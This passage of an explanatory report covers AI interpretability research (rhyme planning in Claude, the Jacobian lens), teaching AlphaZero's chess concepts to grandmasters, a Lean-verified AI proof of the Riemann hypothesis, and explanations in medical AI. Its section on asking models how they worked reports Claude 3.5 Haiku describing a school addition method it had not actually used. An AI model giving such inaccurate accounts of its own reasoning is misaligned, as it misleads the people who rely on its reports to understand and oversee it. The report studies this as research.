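The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Making the same change at any other token in the prompt had no effect on the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

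When the researchers changed the planned ending, the words before it changed too, which is good evidence that the model had an ending available in advance and built the line around it. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the others, or the model doesn't always plan. Across all tasks, the researchers got a satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of prompts. They published the successes, and they say that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

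Studies of other models have had mixed results:

- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The largest could plan one word ahead, for example by writing "an" because "accountant" was coming. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger models. But changing that activity affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line.
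- Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Copying all the activity at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme changed the ending in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied.
- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions and tests. Ma and Rui's result shows that a rhyme can be readable in a model's activity without the model using it there. Jacopin doesn't regard the negative result as a refutation, since the models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Together, these studies suggest that some but not all models plan a rhyme at the line break, so researchers have to check for it in each model.

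### Asking the model how it did it

It would be much easier to ask a model how it produced something. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered with 95. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the size of the answer as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer "ends in 5". The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

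When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They also drew a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same two calculations as before, so the explanation was plausible but not faithful to what the model had done. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums in whatever way produced correct answers.

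The model also used its last-digit features for other tasks. The feature for "6 + 9" was active when the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers rise by one a year, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A reader of the model's own explanation of addition would struggle to discover that arithmetic and citations share a step.

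Models' explanations of their own work are sometimes right. Anthropic describes a case in which the model wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, and features for the intermediate step were active. When the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of any calculation. The cosine result is weaker evidence than the addition case, because the tools miss much of what happens in the model and might have missed the calculation. But a reader can't tell from the wording whether a model's explanation is faithful, including its explanation of how it wrote a poem.

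### Reading words that the model hasn't written

Newer methods try to put a model's internal activity into words directly. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes in the activity h at one layer affect the model's final layer, at that token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for each word is then

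scores = W_U J h

where W_U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. The words with the highest scores are those that the activity makes the model more likely to write, either now or later.

In another couplet, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, as it would if the model were writing towards a planned ending. The lens can also show the steps of a calculation in order. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose in turn to the top of the list in successive layers.

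The lens can put only a small part of the activity into words, never more than 10% of the variation, but that part matters a lot for some tasks. When the researchers removed the strongest words from Sonnet 4.5's activity, its sonnets scored well below those of a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, though it could still write fluently and answer simple questions. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage followed by a question about it, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" only in the activity for the question's words. The model then identified the passage as French, but continued it in good Spanish when asked. So the lens can help explain the choice of a rhyme or a subject, but much of the processing that makes a line grammatical happens in activity the lens can't put into words. The lens is also mostly limited to ideas that fit in a single token.

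Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The text is easier to read than a graph or a list of words, but it can contain false claims and depends on which layer the researchers examine, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method. As with the sum, someone has to check the explanation against what the model does.

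### A good poem and a long one

These results answer some of the four questions from the start of the report much better than others:

| What a person might want to know | New pictures | Rhyming couplets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engineers trained the model | Known | Known to the developer |
| Which inputs mattered | The starting noise and the closest training patches, in small networks | The sound of "grab it", in the carrot couplet |
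| What steps the model computed | Mostly known for small convolutional networks, partly for those with attention | A few important steps, in some poems |
| Why the result is good | Not explained | Not explained |

Asking why a picture or poem is good is the counterpart of asking why an answer is correct. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts pictures of both ordinary and three-legged trousers, but it doesn't measure which picture is better. An attribution graph can show why a line ended in "rabbit", but a reader still has to judge whether a starving rabbit is a good image. A complete record of a human poet's brain activity wouldn't settle that either, so this isn't a failure of the tools.

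Length is a more practical obstacle. An attribution graph explains one token, and Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, before any tests. A sonnet has more than a hundred words, so studying them all would take at least 100 to 200 hours, and most of the graphs might not give a satisfying explanation. Even with an explanation for every word, the researcher would still need to work out how the choices fit together. Anthropic suggests that AI could help, which would save time but also produce more explanations to check.

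## Can people learn what an AI has discovered?

A model may contain a discovery worth learning even if nobody can explain how the model works. Suppose a weather model beats human forecasters because it responds to a cloud shape that tends to come before storms. A forecaster can learn to recognise that shape without knowing which of the model's units respond to it. People can also be sure that a discovery is correct without understanding it, as happened in mathematics in 2026.

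### Signs that doctors had missed

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which experts can't do. The version published in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author, gave areas under the curve of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays. Obvious explanations, such as body mass index alone (0.55) and the patients' diseases (0.61), predicted race much less accurately.

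It isn't clear that doctors could learn anything about the body from this. In 2024 William Lotter showed, using two large collections of chest X-rays, that the technical settings for taking and processing an image influence networks' predictions of a patient's race. To the extent that networks rely on these settings, they are using a shortcut, and the discovery is about how hospitals take X-rays. Lotter thinks many other factors probably contribute too.

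People have learned more from photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that doctors trained, without writing any code, on 84,743 photographs. Doctors knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas, but the network told them apart with 86.5% accuracy on the original collection and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye clinic. On the clinic's photographs, it was 85.4% accurate for healthy eyes but 69.4% accurate for eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision, so it probably relied partly on the fovea.

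Identifying a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina is a convenient test because the correct answer is on record, though nobody needs the photograph to find it out. Knowing how men's and women's eyes differ could also be useful in itself. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* argues that separate diagnostic signs for men and women would make diagnosis more precise.

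In 2023 Delavari and colleagues tried to turn a network's ability into signs that people could use:

1. They trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's.
2. They looked at heatmaps of the network and wrote down 14 guesses about how the retinas differ.
3. They measured all 14 differences in a separate set of photographs, and nine held up.
4. They measured those nine in another new set, and five held up again.

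Men's retinas had longer blood vessels, with more branches and branching points. The vessels covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The team then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance before and did significantly better afterward.

Heatmaps often misrepresent what a network relies on, but that did little harm here because the researchers used them only to get ideas and tested each idea on new photographs. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the network itself relies on the five signs. None of them concerns the fovea, so there may be more signs to find, although the two studies used different networks.

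The same approach could work for MRI. Mauri and colleagues' brain model already produces a map of how each voxel changes with age. A test like the one the ophthalmologists took would show whether radiologists can learn to use that map.

### Finding new ideas in a chess program

The retina researchers had to guess what the network had noticed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from a model and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that plays better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

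The team began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This left out ideas that the program had learned early and probably shared with every good player. From each position they recorded the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v such that

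v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move, where z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity in a rejected one. As before, the dot means multiply and add. Among the lists that work, the method prefers one with few and small entries.

Suppose the network has only two units. In the preferred continuation their activity is (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and in a rejected one it is (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The list (1, 0) works because it gives 3 and 4 for the preferred moves and 1 and 2 for the rejected ones. The list (0, 1) fails at the second move, where it gives 2 for the preferred move and 3 for the rejected one. So whatever the first unit responds to may be the reason for AlphaZero's choice. The researchers call a list that works a concept.

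When researchers tested the method on ideas chess players had already labelled, it usually worked on new positions too. The condition held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for a set of strategic themes, but only about 76% for the concepts built into Stockfish, another chess program. The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single list of this kind, so it may miss others that AlphaZero has.

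Many of the candidates were useless, because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. The team put them through two tests.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It practised on some of those positions and was then scored on others. Students that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the concept's examples had taught the student something specific. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

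The second test was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and worked out the main patterns of network activity in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns and calculated

novelty = error with the human patterns − error with the AlphaZero patterns

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first test and 17 or 18 passed both.

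The novelty score compares games, not what players know. An idea that every grandmaster understands but seldom gets to play might count as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four students were among the best players in the world, and included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each of them first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally took a test on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

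| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +1 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. If we treat the puzzles as independent, luck alone would produce a difference that large only a few per cent of the time. But the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, which is too little to show that this player learned anything.

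The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than luck. The second set of puzzles may simply have been easier, and nobody took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its tendency to give up pieces for space, rather than the particular concepts. The researchers had ruled this out for the student networks by training some of them on random positions. They could have run the same control with people, but few grandmasters have the time.

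The players' comments give some further evidence. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used its bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square where one grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king that could make it worthwhile, several moves later, to give up the queen, the most valuable piece. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and correctly explained what the pawn's advance changed. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before training and two of four afterwards.

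The grandmasters didn't learn other concepts as well. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but not in a later puzzle on the same theme. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which suggests they noticed the idea but didn't trust it.

So the study gives some reason to believe that experts can learn ideas from a model that plays better than they do. It can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from searching through far more continuations than a person can, and puzzles can't teach people to do that.

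### A proof of 17 million lines

In chess, people can at least see the move. In mathematics, AI has produced results that computers have verified and that no person can yet follow from beginning to end. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and the values of s for which the function, once mathematicians have extended it to complex numbers, equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of them lie on a single line, where the real part of s is 1/2. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

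Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude, which he guided over months of work. The proof came without a paper and consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps.

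A successful check doesn't rule out mistakes, as the mathematics blog Xena explained a week earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code might prove a slightly different statement from the one people care about, or exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, where one such bug had recently been found. The post recommends extra tests for code written by AI. Nobody had yet run them systematically on the Lean code that came with about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October.

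For the Riemann hypothesis, people did them within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's standard library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
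- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. According to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems.

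Together these checks leave very little doubt that the hypothesis is true, but none of them required anyone to follow the argument. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, distinguishes between believing a result and knowing it is true in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority and doesn't claim to know that a result is true before studying it personally.

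### What mathematicians have understood so far

Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, which sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen smaller statements, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full.

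Mathematicians can now see roughly how the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis fits together, but they have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres's (2026) round-up of reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Few people know all of that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

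The proof may be easier to learn than its length suggests. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000. At 50 pages a day, a person would need more than three years to read that. But Alpöge had not tried to keep it short, and wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Rubinstein already lists a shortened proof, dated 25 November.

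A long first proof is weak evidence that no short one exists. The shortest proof of some theorem may still be too long for anyone to follow, and nobody knows yet whether the Riemann hypothesis is such a case.

### Is a correct answer enough?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published two months before Alpöge's announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

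The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI solves problems faster than people can do this work, solutions will pile up and people may never learn the ideas in them. They add that teachers choose problems to develop students' skills, so a student who gets the answer from a machine may not develop those skills, even if the answer is right.

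In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He sees formally verified AI proofs as an addition to the same toolkit.

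This is partly right. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without knowing why the hypothesis holds. But a reader confused by any part of the classification could ask an author who understood it, whereas for much of Alpöge's proof there may be nobody to ask except another AI.

In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. Universities count papers when hiring, and journals compete for results. Doğan argues that mathematicians have rewarded output for decades, so they can hardly blame machines for being good at producing it.

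In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists. They define a proof as something people can share that gives them insight, so in their view the Lean code is not a proof. This makes their conclusion true by definition, as with the Lovelace test for creativity. Mathematicians do want what the definition describes, but the hypothesis is true whatever we call the code, and we don't yet know how much of the argument people will come to understand.

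### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches the use of AI in physics, expects other sciences to face the same situation. His earlier article *Physics Insights from Neural Networks* listed discoveries that networks had already made, including new phases of matter and gravitational lenses, which are massive objects that bend the light of galaxies behind them. Those discoveries are fairly easy to learn from, because an astronomer who knows where a lens is can study it in the usual way.

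Krenn worries more about solutions that people can't make sense of even after seeing them. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises his view, drawing on an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. Krenn thinks computers will probably produce such solutions in the near future, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". He would find this unacceptable because physicists want to understand everything from first principles, and a correct prediction doesn't give them that understanding.

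However, Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces small enough to understand. Rubinstein's guide is an early attempt to do this for a mathematical proof. It was quick to write and shows where the difficult pieces are, but thirteen of them still lack a proof that people can read.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, wants to start from the learner instead. She borrows the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from education research, which covers the things a student can't yet do alone but can do with help. A model may have learned many things far outside that zone, and Kim looks for the ones just inside it. This is why the study used some of the strongest players in the world. Kim also feels a personal urgency because she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something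 and have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

Newsroom America reports two doubts about whether this will work outside chess: science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists have to be able to explain their methods to each other. A grandmaster who has learned from examples to find AlphaZero's move can win games without being able to say exactly why the move works, but a physicist who had learned to guess a model's answers in the same way would still have no theory to write down.

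## Do doctors need an explanation, or is testing enough?

A doctor treating a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis. If careful tests show that a model reads brain scans more accurately than radiologists, an explanation may not add much. Several philosophers and doctors have argued that it adds very little, and that hospitals should choose AI the way they choose drugs, by how well it does in tests.

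### The argument for testing

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work in trials, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Researchers can measure how reliable a model is without knowing how it works.
3. The explanations now available for individual outputs don't make doctors' decisions safer.
4. So doctors may rely on a well-tested opaque model, and hospitals shouldn't give up accuracy to get an explanation.

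The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors use some treatments without fully understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. A convincing account of how a treatment works can also be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, but a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. London concluded that where medical knowledge is this incomplete, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

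In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the premise about measurement a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it is usually right, even if the doctor can't follow that process. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks that the software calculates correctly and matches known answers, tests of whether small changes upset the results, the past record of similar methods, and the judgement of experts. They also argue that explaining an opaque model with a second algorithm only raises the question of whether to trust the second one. But they think a doctor still has to decide whether acting on a reliable output is right for the patient.

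Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that it is a "false hope" to expect explanations such as heatmaps to reassure anyone about a single decision. A heatmap of a chest X-ray may mark part of a lung, but the doctor has to guess what the model responded to there, and will probably assume it was whatever a doctor would have noticed. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, though they still think explanations can help developers look for faults in a model as a whole.

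The heatmap tests described earlier support this premise for most post hoc methods. The premise doesn't apply to models designed to be understandable, such as Mauri and colleagues' model of brain ageing.

### Do we expect more of machines than of doctors?

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often apply a double standard, demanding a kind of transparency from algorithms that no human expert provides. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but can't describe the brain activity that led to it. Zerilli and colleagues think a machine should have to give the same general kind of reasons, but not a record of its inner workings.

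Radiologists make judgements that they can't fully explain. In a 2016 study by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists saw mammograms for half a second each. They could distinguish abnormal from normal ones better than chance, but could not say where the abnormality was. They even did better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other.

People can also give plausible reasons that don't reflect how they made a decision. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a method it had not used.

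The double-standard argument is a good reply to anyone who would reject a model only because nobody can describe its steps. But there are reasons to be more careful with models than with people. Doctors have long experience of other doctors' mistakes, but a model may fail because of a change in the image that no person would notice. A fault in a popular model also affects more patients than one radiologist's bad habit, because it is present in every hospital that uses the model.

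These differences justify more testing, but not necessarily more explanation. Models are also much easier to test than people. A researcher can run the same model on a scan thousands of times, changing one thing each time, without fatigue or memory of previous answers affecting the results.

### What tests can miss

Test results apply only to patients like those in the test. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, points out that accuracy scores measure outcomes, not reasoning. In one of its examples, models for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition.

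Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, and 80 of them are already being treated with a drain. A model finds 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20. Overall it finds 84%, which sounds good, but it misses 12 of the 20 untreated patients. Testing the model separately on untreated patients would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of doing that.

Rare conditions are harder to test. If a test includes 30 patients with a rare tumour and the model gets all 30 right, its true error rate for that tumour could still be almost 10%. A model that is wrong 9.5% of the time would get 30 in a row right with probability

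(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one time in 20. Understanding could help here, because it can justify predictions about cases that nobody has tested. Engineers know how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried because they understand the forces involved. If researchers knew that a model measured the same properties in rare tumours as in common ones, they would have a reason to trust it with both. But they would need to know the steps the model computes, and nobody yet knows those for a large MRI model.

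The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's input changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or updates its software. Pritha and colleagues' liver models did noticeably worse on scanners they had not trained on. A hospital therefore needs to test a model on its own scans and retest it after such changes, as it would a measuring instrument.

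When a model makes a harmful mistake, someone also has to find out whether it will happen again. Good average accuracy doesn't help with this. But investigators often need a record of what went into the model more than an explanation of its weights. Pritha and colleagues, for example, found their cropping mistake without interpreting the models. According to the review, radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgements, while legal liability may be shared with hospitals, manufacturers and others. Without a record of what went into the model, it would be hard to work out who was at fault.

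Doctors may also owe patients reasons for a treatment recommendation. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall pointed out in 2019 that a system that recommends treatments may rank them by how long patients survive, while a particular patient may care more about avoiding side effects. A patient who hears only that the computer recommends surgery can't tell that the ranking depends on a value they don't share. To protect this patient, the doctor has to know what goal the engineers chose for the system, not the steps it computes.

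### Do explanations protect doctors from a bad model?

All these replies depend on the assumption that doctors would make better decisions with explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this assumption. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine. Each read descriptions of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

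Two of the descriptions came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were by themselves. Another six came with a model's predictions, half from a normal model and half from a deliberately biased one. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

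Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the normal model raised it, and the heatmaps made little difference in either case. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps did show the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even so, seeing the heatmaps did not restore the clinicians' accuracy.

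The heatmaps may still have helped. Their estimated benefit with the biased model was 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have undone more than half the damage or made it slightly worse. The clinicians were also reading descriptions online rather than treating real patients. Still, a hospital can't count on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model.

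A study of chest X-rays by Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) suggests that a more persuasive explanation isn't necessarily safer. They gave 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, simulated AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. One marked the relevant part of the X-ray, and the other compared it with typical X-rays from other patients. When the advice was right, doctors who saw marked areas were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparisons. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. The study didn't compare either kind of explanation with advice alone, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no explanation.

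### Seven radiologists in Padua

There is much less evidence about MRI. For *Assessing the Value of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Frasson, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on MRI scans of the pelvis and legs to distinguish patients with distal myopathies from healthy people. Distal myopathies are rare diseases in which fat gradually replaces muscle, often starting in the lower legs.

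Both networks were about 89% accurate, but the test images came from only one patient and one healthy person, out of seven patients and six healthy people in the whole collection. The published figures imply that both networks labelled all 145 image pieces from the patient as diseased, but also about 30% of the 82 pieces from the healthy person. On a radiologist's advice, the team had chosen a healthy person with more body fat to make the test harder. They suspect that the networks relied partly on fat under the skin, although the disease affects fat inside the muscles.

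Seven radiologists then classified some of the test images (apparently ten each) and rated heatmaps made in several ways. Six were trainees, whose accuracy averaged 80%. The seventh had nine years' experience, and the study used this person's answers as the standard for the others.

In five cases, a radiologist had given the wrong diagnosis and the AI had suggested the right one. None of the radiologists changed their diagnosis after seeing the explanation. Five cases are very few. Even if an explanation changed a radiologist's mind 40% of the time, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no changes in five cases. No comparison group saw the AI's answer alone, so the radiologists may have distrusted the AI with or without an explanation. They had some reason to distrust it, given how the networks treated the healthy person's scans.

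Most of the heatmaps' median ratings were neutral or low. SHAP and one method that averaged several heatmaps did best, with a median of 4 out of 5 for usefulness, but neither scored above neutral for reliability. The radiologists also disagreed about which heatmap was best. No more than three of the seven chose the same method for any image, and for one image they chose seven different methods. Frasson and colleagues report that experienced radiologists preferred more precise heatmaps and trainees preferred broader ones, but this contrast depends on a single experienced radiologist.

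### Trust is different from accuracy

Making doctors trust AI more would have helped the radiologists in Padua, who ignored good advice, but it would have made things worse in the American study, where bad advice misled the clinicians. A useful explanation would make doctors more likely to accept advice when it is right and to reject it when it is wrong.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 20 patients, each of whom has one of two diseases, so one of them must be right every time. The table shows how many patients end up with the right diagnosis:

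| How the doctor responds to disagreement | Model right about 12 of the 20 | Model right about 4 of the 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the model half the time | 10 | 10 |
| Follows it three-quarters of the time | 11 | 7 |
| Follows it three-quarters of the time when it is right and a quarter of the time when it is wrong | 15 | 15 |

An explanation that only increases the doctor's trust in the model moves the doctor from the top row to the middle row. This adds one correct diagnosis if the model is good and loses three if it is bad. An explanation that helps the doctor recognise the model's mistakes leads to 15 correct diagnoses in both cases.

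Tirtha Chanda and colleagues (2024) asked 116 dermatologists to judge whether skin spots were melanoma, first alone, then with a model's answers, and finally with its answers and reasons. Seeing the reasons made the dermatologists trust the model more and feel more confident in their own diagnoses, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate than seeing the answers alone. Asking doctors whether they like an explanation therefore can't show whether it helps patients.

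### What the law requires

In the United States, the FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, but Congress has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

- The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain other signals from the body.
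- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or the results of published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

MRI software fails the condition about images, no matter how well anyone can explain its output. The FDA's guidance names MRI and counts image enhancement as processing, so the condition excludes reconstruction software as well as diagnostic models. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but those rules apply if the software also analyses the image.

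For software that can qualify, the FDA recommends explaining "the basis" with a plain-language summary of the general method, a description of the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The term doesn't mean the steps a model computes. The FDA also recommends that the software alert the user to problems with a particular patient's data, such as missing values. Most of this is the evidence that Durán and Jongsma would ask for. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover the requirements for software that does count as a device.

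European law is changing. Manufacturers of medical devices already have to provide clinical evidence that their products are safe and work. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output, but developers don't have to reveal the steps behind each diagnosis.

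These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start date to 2 August 2028 and made other changes:

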